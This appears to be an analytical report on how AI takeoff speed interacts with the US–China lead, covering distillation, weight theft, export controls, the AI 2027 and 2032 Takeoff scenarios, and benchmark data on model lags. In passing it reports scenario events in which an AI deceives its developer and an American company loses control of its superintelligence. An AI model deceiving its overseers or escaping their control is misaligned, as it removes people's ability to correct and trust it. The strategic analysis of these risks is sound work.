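**Keeping the best models for internal use.** In the table, a leader that sells GPT-7 but keeps GPT-8 has a lead of 12 months instead of six over a follower with equal chips. Some evidence suggests that withholding models protects them from distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that seven Chinese developers distilled Claude after February, all by targeting models on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. But a company can count only the attempts it detects, and withholding a model doesn't stop staff from leaving or thieves from breaking in.

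If followers could copy any model a company released, the company's lead would depend on how long it used each model internally before release. As progress sped up, a company that released each model when the next one was ready would release GPT-7 after six months and GPT-8 after three. Its lead would shrink from six months to three, although it would still be one generation ahead. A company that always waited six months would keep a six-month lead, and the capability gap would grow with each generation.

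Outsiders have little data on these delays. Toner told the Senate committee that companies sometimes use unreleased models in their own research and decide for themselves what to reveal about their progress. A company that withholds a model loses sales that would help pay for chips. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a long delay makes it harder for rivals to trust each other to go slowly.

Anthropic restricts who can use Claude by not selling access in China, but Uren describes a grey market where resellers do. They create accounts in bulk and recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks. Some charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers for distillation.

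In 2026 the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but had lifted them by the end of June. Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Milder restrictions probably raise the cost of copying more than they delay it.

The follower's smaller compute is a better reply, as the table's last column shows. A follower with a tenth of the chips finishes nine months late even if it gets GPT-8's weights and methods. The law and policy journal Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent, a ratio of roughly five to one.

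Renting a model partly offsets this shortage, because the model runs on the leader's chips. The follower still needs its own chips for experiments and training, and the leader can limit how much outsiders use its models. Anthropic's policy paper argues that cutting off access to both chips and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't derive this range from a model.

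### What is a stolen model worth?

Stealing weights differs from other copying because the follower gets the results of the leader's computation as well as its ideas. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that steals only the algorithms can't train the same model until its own effective compute has grown tenfold. That takes 20 months if its effective compute doubles every six months, and two months if progress is ten times as fast. A follower that steals the weights only has to get the model running. Such a theft is a central event in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*.

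The next table again assumes that the toy model's follower has half the leader's chips, starts six months behind and does no other copying. It also assumes that the follower can use the stolen model immediately, so the theft resets the lead to zero. The leader then regains about 0.41 months of lead for each month of its takeoff that remains.

| When the theft happens | Final lead, 12-month takeoff | Final lead, 36-month takeoff |
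|---|---|---|
| Never | 11 months | 21 months |
| At the start | 5 months | 15 months |
| Halfway through | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 1.2 months | 3.7 months |

A late theft does more damage because it erases a longer lead and gives the leader less time to rebuild one. The theft saves the follower six months at the start of either takeoff, but halfway through it saves 8.5 months in the short takeoff and 13.5 months in the long one.

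The final lead also depends on the leader's pace after a theft. Suppose the theft happens halfway through the 12-month takeoff. If the leader then doubles its pace, perhaps because a new data centre opens, and the follower's pace stays the same, the leader finishes 5.5 months ahead instead of 2.5.

A stolen model also goes out of date faster in a fast takeoff. If the follower needs two months to get it running, the leader will have made two more months of progress. At the normal pace, with software doubling every six months, the leader's software would be 26 percent better than the stolen version. At ten times that pace, the leader's software would be ten times as good as the stolen version.

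### When does faster takeoff enlarge the lead?

The table below compares a faster takeoff with a slower one for each channel, holding the developers' relative budgets and research speeds constant.

| Channel | Effect of faster takeoff on the lead in months | Effect on the capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods and cheaper training that everyone can use | Shortens it | None |
| Distillation or released weights, if the leader releases each model when the next is ready | Shortens it | Stays at about one generation |
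| Distillation or released weights, if the leader waits a fixed number of months | None | Widens it |
| Staff moves and continual spying | Lengthens it if it starts above its long-run length, shortens it if below | Widens it |
| Stolen algorithms that the follower's own AI puts to use | Shortens it if the follower's AI speeds up too | None if both speed up equally |
| One theft of weights at a given stage of takeoff | Shortens it | None |

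The row for staff moves and spying follows from the toy model's diffusion formula, in which a faster takeoff leaves less time for copying to move the lead toward its long-run length.

Faster takeoff can also lengthen the lead by making the leader's models harder to copy. A leader whose models improve quickly may stop selling the best ones, especially if they are dangerous or more valuable for its own research. Followers could then distill only older models, and would have more reason to steal the weights of the best ones.

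A short takeoff also leaves less time for theft. If thieves have a 3 percent chance of success each month, they have a 31 percent chance of stealing the weights during a 12-month takeoff and a 67 percent chance during a 36-month one. A faster takeoff therefore makes the leader more likely to keep its whole lead, but gives it less time to rebuild that lead if a theft succeeds.

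## How do US–China scenarios connect takeoff speed with who is ahead?

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent. OpenBrain goes from automating coding to building superintelligence in nine months, with DeepCent about two months behind in the later stages. The authors forecast the takeoff with a simulation, but the lag comes from events in the story. These include the theft of an AI model, which a modeller could have given a probability but a scenario writer had to either include or leave out.

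### How did AI 2027 forecast takeoff?

Takeoff in the scenario starts with a "superhuman coder". A company with this AI could use 5 percent of its compute to run 30 times as many AIs as it has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human coder. This milestone is more demanding than the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project adopted later.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) first estimates how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or extra compute. It then estimates a research multiplier for each milestone, which is how many times faster software improves when AI of that level helps.

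| Milestone | Research multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone | Median forecast | Date in story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

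A superhuman AI researcher can do everything the best human researcher does, but faster and in many copies. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence is vastly better than any human at every cognitive task.

The multipliers compress 118 years of human work into about a year. If the multiplier rises smoothly in percentage terms between milestones, the three steps take about 4.8, 3.6 and 1.9 months. The simulation, which also allows for uncertainty in each estimate, gives a median of roughly a year for the whole takeoff.

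Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the inputs are mostly judgement. The multiplier of 5, for example, reflects a guess that coding would become about 100 times faster, but waiting for experiments and interpreting their results would not. The middle 80 percent of their estimates for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. Their estimates for the arrival of superintelligence range from June 2027 to after 2100.

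Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the takeoff forecast mainly set out the team's reasoning. It influenced the spacing of the milestones, but the team didn't generate the story from it. Making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have taken a lot of rewriting.

### Where does the two-month lag come from?

The story gives these figures for the race:

| Date | OpenBrain | China | China's lag |
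|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Uses its AI to speed up research | Has 12% of the world's AI compute and starts merging its companies' research | About 6 months |
| February 2027 | Has Agent-2, which triples the pace of software progress | Steals Agent-2's weights | Not given |
| August 2027 | 20% of world compute, research multiplier of 25 | 10% of world compute, research multiplier of 10 | 2 months |
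| October 2027 | Considers slowing down after signs that its AI is deceiving it | Keeps racing | 2 months |

The compute figures come from a forecast that Romeo Dean, another of the authors, made early on, and the team carried them into the story more or less unchanged. The writers chose the lags. The *Takeoff Forecast* simulation follows a single leading project, so it can't produce a lag, and the authors give no equation for how many months a chip shortage adds to the lag.

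DeepCent's multiplier of 10 in August is the same as OpenBrain's in June, so the August multipliers express the two-month lag in different units and aren't separate evidence of the gap.

The toy model at least provides a way to check whether the lag is a reasonable size. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute, like the slower follower in the model, so OpenBrain's lead grows by about 0.41 months for each month of its own progress. If the theft reset the lead to zero in February, OpenBrain would be 2.5 months ahead by August. That is close to the story's two months, especially since a Chinese spy keeps passing on algorithmic secrets, which would narrow the lead. If the theft had failed and China had been six months behind in February, it would have been about 8.5 months behind in August.

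This difference is important to the plot because in October a committee of company and government representatives has to choose between slowing down and racing on. The main argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is only two months behind. With an eight-month lead, the committee could have paused for longer. According to Lifland, the team tried to write an ending in which OpenBrain slowed down for more than two or three months, but struggled to find realistic geopolitical assumptions that would allow it.

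Even if the lag stays at two months, the gap in research progress also grows as research speeds up. The two months before August contain about 2.7 years of human-speed software research, and the two months before November contain about 21 years.

AI 2027 depicts only one takeoff speed, though its authors thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. One takeoff speed and one lag can't show whether the two are correlated. If takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence took 45 months instead of nine, and nothing else changed, OpenBrain's lead would grow by almost 19 months during takeoff instead of four. But other things would probably change in 45 months, and the argument that slow takeoff favours China starts from that point.

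### What happened to the other competitors?

In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, leads the others by three to nine months. In July 2027 the others release AI that approaches what OpenBrain had in January. They also call for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but without success. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 and fails, while America's allies get limited access to OpenBrain's models.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Lifland whether a close contest among several companies would have changed the outcome. Lifland thought it could. Companies with close rivals would probably release their best models sooner, so the public would see more of what AI could do. They might also trust each other less and race harder, but no single company would gain as much power.

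The team chose one leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they began writing in early 2024. By the time they published, the race looked closer, but changing the number of companies would have affected every later scene. Lifland now considers a close race more likely and thinks the team could have foreseen it. OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using far more compute than its rivals, and compute didn't stay concentrated.

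The trailing companies' chips still matter to the race with China. In August 2027 the White House considers giving these companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent.

Under the toy model's assumptions, merging the American companies would let OpenBrain finish in 2.5 months instead of four and increase its final lead over DeepCent from 3.7 months to 5.1. If those companies stayed separate and roughly equal, takeoff would be slower and the lead over China shorter. The decision to write about one dominant company therefore affects both takeoff speed and the lead, although neither causes the other.

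### Is a lag of three to six months what the chips imply?

Many readers thought the authors had underestimated China. Their reply, the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, is based on compute. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent, and projects little change through 2027. Export controls raise the cost of compute by about 60 percent for Chinese companies, which spend about a quarter as much on chips as American companies do.

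The authors expected a lag of only three to six months through 2028, despite the fivefold advantage, because they argued that progress depends on how much compute a single project has. Google had about 15 percent of the world's compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China merged its efforts, one Chinese project could have 10 percent, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company.

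The reply doesn't include a conversion from a 1.5- to 2-fold compute advantage to months of lead. A plausible one is the formula from Pilz and colleagues' example, in which everyone uses the same algorithms. If effective compute doubles every six months, a 1.5-fold advantage is worth 3.5 months and a twofold advantage is worth six.

But the same formula gives a much shorter lag during takeoff. By June 2027 in the story, AI has sped up overall progress about fivefold, so the same advantage would amount to a lag of 0.7 to 1.2 months. A lag of three to six months would last through takeoff only if the algorithms stopped spreading. *Why America Wins* argues that they would keep spreading, because companies hire each other's researchers and learn from each other's products, and because strict security would drive researchers away.

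The authors also reject the idea that China's larger talent pool could make up for its lack of chips. They estimate that even if AI multiplied the research workforce by 1,000, with every AI as good as the best human researchers, progress would speed up only 25-fold. By comparison, they think having two to four times as much human talent would barely matter.

This conclusion is too strong. If 1,000 times the talent gives a speed-up of 25, and each doubling helps by the same percentage, then twice the talent gives a speed-up of 1.4 and four times the talent gives 1.9. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because the 1,000-fold increase also comes with better researchers, but the first doublings usually help more than later ones when compute is scarce. A twofold to fourfold talent advantage could therefore offset much of a 1.5-fold or twofold compute advantage.

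In the reply, the authors concede that China will be in a strong position if takeoff doesn't begin until the 2030s, because it will have had time to build its own chip industry and already has plentiful energy. With weak enforcement of export controls, they expect America's lead to be slight in 2027 and close to zero by 2030. With strong enforcement, they think it could last until 2035 or later. These estimates depend on when takeoff happens, not on how fast it is.

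### Does slow takeoff favour China?

Dean later wrote a scenario with two speeds. Romeo Dean's *A 2032 Takeoff Story* took three Sundays to write, and Dean warns that it isn't well researched. It starts in 2026 and reaches the superhuman coder in January 2033, where it splits in two:

| | Fast branch | Slow branch |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of AI | Learns from 1,000 times less data | Learns on the job, from deployment |
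| Superintelligence | Late summer 2033, in the United States | June 2035, in China |
| Time since superhuman coder | About 8 months | 29 months |
| Nearest rival | Other American companies, two months behind at the start | United States, four months behind at the end |

Dean explains in a footnote that fast takeoff and American victory are correlated because America starts with more compute. A slow takeoff gives China time to catch up on chips, expand its industry, and use its larger numbers of people and robots to gather experience for AI to learn from. Dean also argues in the footnote that a slow takeoff gives people more time to work out how to control AI. In the fast branch, the American company eventually loses control of its superintelligence, while in the slow branch China keeps control.

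A fast takeoff favours whichever country is ahead at the start, partly because it leaves less time for the order to change. In the story, Chinese chip production doubles every year in the early 2030s, while production in the Western supply chain grows by about 60 percent a year. At those rates, Chinese production rises relative to Western production by 17 percent over eight months and by 75 percent over 29 months.

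A fast takeoff favours America only because of when the superhuman coder arrives. Chinese production of computing power matches Western production in early 2034, after one branch ends and before the other does. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2035, a fast takeoff would favour China. If it arrived in January 2028, a 29-month takeoff would end with China still producing less than half as much computing power each year as the West. Which country benefits from a slow takeoff therefore depends on when Chinese chipmaking is assumed to catch up. Dean has since become less confident in that assumption, and now puts the story's timetable for Chinese chipmaking equipment at about the 30th percentile of the plausible range, where a lower percentile means faster progress.

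Yearly production also differs from the stock of chips in use. Suppose both sides' production had grown at the story's rates for years, and 30 percent of chips wore out each year, as in GATE. When Chinese production matched American production in early 2034, China would have 78 percent as much total computing power as the United States, and would need about another year to catch up. Other figures in the story favor China more. Its chips cost a fifth as much as American ones, and American companies spend two to three times as much, so China would buy 1.7 to 2.5 times as many chips. China could also lead with a smaller total if it put nearly all its chips into one project.

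The two branches differ in more than speed. AI in the slow branch learns mainly from deployment, so progress depends on how many people and robots use it. If research were just as slow because experiments needed huge amounts of compute, the country with more chips would benefit. Even a need for deployment data doesn't clearly favour China. Earlier in the story, American companies have more data from AI that works on computers, while China has more from robots, so a slow takeoff that depended on office work could favour America.

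When one very efficient idea makes takeoff fast, as in the fast branch, the leader might find it hardest to stay ahead. China's spies obtain the algorithms and code for the superhuman coder, but China can't copy it quickly because training took more than six months and used vast amounts of user data. The next system needs far less data and overtakes top human experts within a few days of training on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip. If that took four days, a follower with the same algorithm and a tenth of the chips would need 40 days. The leading company worries that rivals have stolen the method.

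One reader questioned how much China's energy advantage would matter. The reader estimated that running a $20,000 chip almost continuously on solar power in Texas would require about $4,100 of panels and batteries, only about a fifth of the chip's price. Another reader replied that American rules often stop people from building power plants where they need them. If so, China's advantage comes from being able to build quickly, and a longer takeoff would give it more time to build.

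Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China tries to catch up on chips while relying on its strength in applying technology, for instance in advanced manufacturing. A slow takeoff gives that strategy time to work, whereas a fast one might end before China had put much AI to use.

### Would the follower have to surrender?

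In the slow branch, China's superintelligence directs nearly a billion robots and doubles both their number and its computing power every month. It builds defences that can stop nuclear missiles, and the United States surrenders.

A reader objected that industrial superiority wouldn't give China that much power. A country that could stop missiles might still be unable to stop a nuclear bomb in a shipping container, and it would also need defences against engineered diseases and every other cheap, destructive weapon. America's AI, though weaker, would already be superhuman and could help design such weapons. America could threaten retaliation to gain enough time to finish its own superintelligence. The reader compared this with 1994, when the United States decided against attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

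If the reader is right, China could have a four-month lead without gaining control of the world. The objection also applies to the fast branch, in which China would be deterring America. Speed could still affect deterrence, because a follower needs time to design new weapons and convince the leader that they work. In a takeoff of a few months, the follower might have only the weapons it already owned.

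The last stage of the story's slow takeoff is also fast. China builds a superintelligent AI researcher in April 2035 and superintelligence in June, before America has built even a superintelligent AI researcher. A takeoff can therefore last more than two years and still leave the follower only weeks to respond to the most dangerous systems.

### What do the 2026 estimates imply?

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates America's lead over China at about four to eight months. It adds that if American developers halted, China would need roughly a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

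These two figures imply that in the year after a halt, China would cover the ground America had covered in four to eight months. Its average pace would therefore be 33 to 67 percent of America's at the same capabilities. An estimate based on compute is similar. China has just under a fifth of America's high-end compute, so if speed scales with the square root of compute, its relative speed would be about 43 percent.

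The next table applies the toy model's formula for a slower follower to these speeds, assuming that copying stops completely and the US then completes a one-year takeoff.

| Current lead | Implied relative speed | Lead at the end of a one-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33% | 28 months |
| 6 months | 50% | 18 months |
| 8 months | 67% | 14 months |

The scenario with the smallest US lead today produces the largest US lead later. If China would need a year to catch up without copying but is only four months behind, it must be relying heavily on copying, so it would lose the most ground if copying stopped.

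This calculation probably overstates China's own speed. During a halt, China could still distil American models already on sale and use algorithms it had already obtained. In Gan's model of a pause, which assumes the same catch-up time, the follower's own research starts at about 13 percent of the leader's pace on the same date. Growth in China's chip supply during the year would also help it catch up, even if its research remained inefficient.

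The estimates describe 2026, before takeoff starts, and the post doesn't explain how they were derived. If the halt came midway through takeoff, China would have to do research with much weaker AI than America had used, and a year might not be enough to catch up. China might also have stolen the best American model a week before the halt.

This post also contains the example behind Gan's models. The post gives the 18-month takeoff and the 75 percent risk only "for the sake of example", and expresses high uncertainty about takeoff speed.

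### When the lead determines the speed

The post argues that America could use its lead to slow down. The usual question is how takeoff speed affects the lead, but here a leader with time to spare can make takeoff slower.

The group had compared several strategies in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026. It recommends a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, Lifland estimated how long takeoff would last under each strategy, from the Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over:

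| Plan | What happens | Takeoff | Effect on America's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race | About 1 year | No deliberate change |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | Shortens it |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows American companies | About 1.5 years | Shortens it |
| B | America sabotages China's AI projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | Lengthens it, then uses it up |
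| A | America and China agree to slow down and share research | About 6 years | Lets others catch up |

Among the plans without a deal, a longer lead allows a slower takeoff, but Plan A has the slowest takeoff of any plan and the smallest lead. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would let companies in several countries reach comparable capabilities instead of allowing one project to get far ahead. It combines openness, which speeds up the followers in the toy model, with a rule that slows everyone down.

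Pooling these plans would give no simple relationship between takeoff speed and lead, and the result would depend heavily on the probability of each plan. Five of the authors gave estimates. All five considered the race in Plan D most likely, at 25 to 50 percent, and gave Plan A 3 to 15 percent.

If the US slows down by a month, its lead over China doesn't necessarily shrink by a month. *How to pace the US frontier* points out that China would have weaker American models to distil and steal, and that American companies would have time to improve their security. If those companies raced with poor security, China might get superhuman AI almost as soon as they did. By slowing down, the US could therefore reach superhuman AI with a longer lead.

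The size of this effect depends on how long security takes to improve. Suppose China is six months behind, has a relative speed of 50 percent, and can steal any American model for the next year, until American companies finish securing their computers. If the Americans reach superhuman AI in nine months, China can steal it immediately. If they take 15 months, China can last steal a model three months before they finish. At half speed, China then needs six months to do the remaining work, so America finishes three months ahead. A longer timeline would add to the lead only if China had to do the additional work itself. If the leader paused after securing its models, China would catch up.

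### Can policy set the lead on its own?

Anthropic's policy paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States enforces its chip controls and stops unauthorised distillation, and it leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the second, it does neither, and China reaches near parity. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the first outcome because the restrictions would protect its models from copying.

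Here policy determines the lead, whereas in Dean's story it depends largely on takeoff speed. But policy and takeoff speed can't be entirely separated. If everyone used the same algorithms and effective compute doubled every six months, the leader would need four to 16 times as much compute as the follower to be 12 to 24 months ahead. The present American advantage of about five to one would give a lead of 14 months, which is within Anthropic's range. If progress became three times as fast, the same advantage would give a lead of less than five months, and a 12-month lead would require 64 times as much compute. To keep a lead of a year or more through a fast takeoff, America would also have to keep its new algorithms secret.

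The former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, treat the pace of AI progress and the ease of catching up as separate questions. This makes room for combinations that a single line from slow takeoff to fast takeoff would leave out. The scenarios already cover all four:

| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Dean's fast branch, in which China lacks the data to copy the leading model | *AI 2027*, in which theft brings China close behind |
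| Slow takeoff | Plan B, in which sabotage holds China back | Dean's slow branch, in which the new method spreads within months |

Writers can imagine all four combinations, so takeoff speed alone is not enough to predict who leads. The combinations aren't necessarily equally likely, but a government that planned only for the top-left and bottom-right combinations would miss half of the possibilities.

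The pace of AI progress can also change how easy it is to catch up, so takeoff speed and who is ahead are not fully separate questions. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to rapid progress by wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, and catches the last Chinese spy. With slower progress, officials might have seen less reason to wiretap, and the spy could have kept sending secrets to Beijing.

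## Have gaps widened as AI progress has sped up?

AI progress sped up in late 2024 and, by one measure, again in early 2026. Scenario writers can pair any takeoff speed with any lead, but the scores of models released since then show how the gaps between developers actually changed.

### How much has progress sped up?

The newest evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers measure how well the model predicts. They show it the start of a sentence and record the probability it gives to the actual next word. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, and a lower loss means better prediction.

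On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), accepting that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. At those losses, the models typically assign the correct next token (a word or part of one) probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent.

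Most of the improvement in pretraining loss is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier pace, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years instead of about one.

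This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. The difference came from later stages of training, which loss doesn't measure. The test text is also a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have affected the early figures.

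The sharp bend may also partly reflect catching up. In the discussion thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the slow years before 2026 make that year's progress look more unusual than it was.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded with his company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. Each company tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a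 lower loss, 0.876, but its score of 137 is between the other two.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by six points per year until the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and by 14 points per year afterwards. The highest score in its data, Claude Fable 5's in June 2026, is within a point of the second trend line. So the index shows one acceleration, in 2024, and no further one by mid-2026.

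Loss and the capability indices give different results for 2026. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that predicts each token better may gain less from writing out a long chain of reasoning.

The 2024 acceleration is therefore the better test of how the speed of progress affects the gaps between competitors, because it shows up in capabilities and there are almost two years of data since then.

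### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American. In data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

An average over three years can't show whether the lag changed when progress sped up. The next table uses the ECI scores that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. The lag on each day is the number of months since the release of the first American model to reach the best Chinese score so far. The gap is the difference between the best American and best Chinese scores on the same day.

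| Period | Average lag | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 12.6 months | 7.9 points |
| July–December 2024 | 9.9 months | 6.9 points |
| January–June 2025 | 3.8 months | 5.3 points |
| July–December 2025 | 6.0 months | 5.6 points |
| January–June 2026 | 6.6 months | 8.9 points |
| 1 July–13 August 2026 | 5.5 months | 6.5 points |

The frontier moved more than twice as fast after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The lag averaged 13.8 months from January 2024 until then and 5.5 months from then until August 2026, while the capability gap stayed almost the same, averaging 7.0 points in the first period and 6.9 in the second.

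The toy model predicts this if followers speed up along with the leader, whether through shared methods or faster copying. If copying had stayed at a fixed human pace and the lag had remained at 13.8 months, the gap would have grown to about 16 points.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chinese developers were already catching up before progress accelerated. They were about 24 points behind in early September 2023 and fewer than five behind by the following summer. A young industry with growing budgets would probably have shortened its lag even if frontier progress had not sped up. GPT-4 also distorts the early figures, because it was unusually advanced for its time when it came out in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it for 18 months.

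The later rows show how much the lag can change when speed does not. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the American frontier stayed on the same trend, but the average lag rose from 3.8 to 6.6 months and the gap from 5.3 to 8.9 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then reduced both in a single day in July 2026. Other influences on the lag are evidently about as large as the speed effect the comparison is meant to detect.

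The measured gap also depends on the method. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as companies release models, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. An analyst can measure the lag from the leader's model just above that score, from the one just below, or from a smooth trend line, which scaling01 prefers. On Epoch AI's scores, these methods give lags of 1.1, 4.3 and 2.2 months respectively for DeepSeek's R1, and 4.4, 5.3 and 5.1 months for Kimi K3.

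The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the model 2.8 to 7.1 months behind. If the lag changes by only a month or two from one model to the next, that is therefore weak evidence that the gap is widening or narrowing.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap overlaps with the last one.

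Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models were three months and about seven ECI points behind closed ones. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months and eight points, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening.

The gap in points may have widened by much more than the rise from seven to eight suggests. The October estimate was seven points, which was then about the difference between o3 and GPT-5. Epoch AI has since revised its scores, and those two models are now only three points apart. The 2026 estimate was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is still almost nine.

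The 2026 gaps in months and in points are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so a points gap of that size should correspond to much more than four months. One possible reason is that the gap in months was measured at moments when an open model had just caught up with an older closed one, while the gap in points covers the whole period.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, shows how much that choice can matter. Raschka used a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and counted the days between an open model's release and the first public proprietary model to match its score:

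| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had replaced it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Measuring only on release days therefore records followers' lag when it is smallest.

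These lags show no clear trend, but each month of lag may now mean a larger gap in capability. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Closed models had passed 323 points, the score of Amazon Ergo, 177 days earlier and 337 points 93 days earlier. These figures imply that the top closed score rose by about five points a month over the summer and ten a month since. The estimate is rough, because the closed models that first passed those scores may have scored well above them. If it is right, the capability gap can widen while the lag stays at about three months.

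Earlier in the year, one trend seemed to show open models drawing level. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, a post for the AI company Doubleword, extended a line through their lags on another Artificial Analysis index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's comparison. Dborin rightly doubted the result, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had been almost flat, at just under five months.

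Mozilla, which supports open AI, found a similar lag with a different measure. Its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In those data, task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones.

If both rates continued, open models would cover a year of closed-frontier progress in about eight and a half months, so the lag would shrink by about three and a half months. Raschka's figures show no such narrowing, so at least one of the two doubling times is probably temporary.

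On some skills, open models are further behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open model, GLM-5.3, lags by six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the estimate to October 2026 and reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

### Have the leading American labs moved apart?

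Comparing American companies with each other avoids some differences between countries, such as access to chips. The next table gives each company's best ECI score so far, with the best Chinese score for comparison.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 135.2 | 133.1 |
| 1 July 2025 | 147.5 | 143.0 | 145.8 | 142.0 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 150.0 | 153.1 | 146.5 |
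| 13 August 2026 | 161.7 | 162.5 | 157.1 | 157.3 |

Just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, Anthropic led by about one point. OpenAI then sped up, and by January 2025 it led by more than eight points, or 3.6 months. Anthropic took until 2026 to close the gap.

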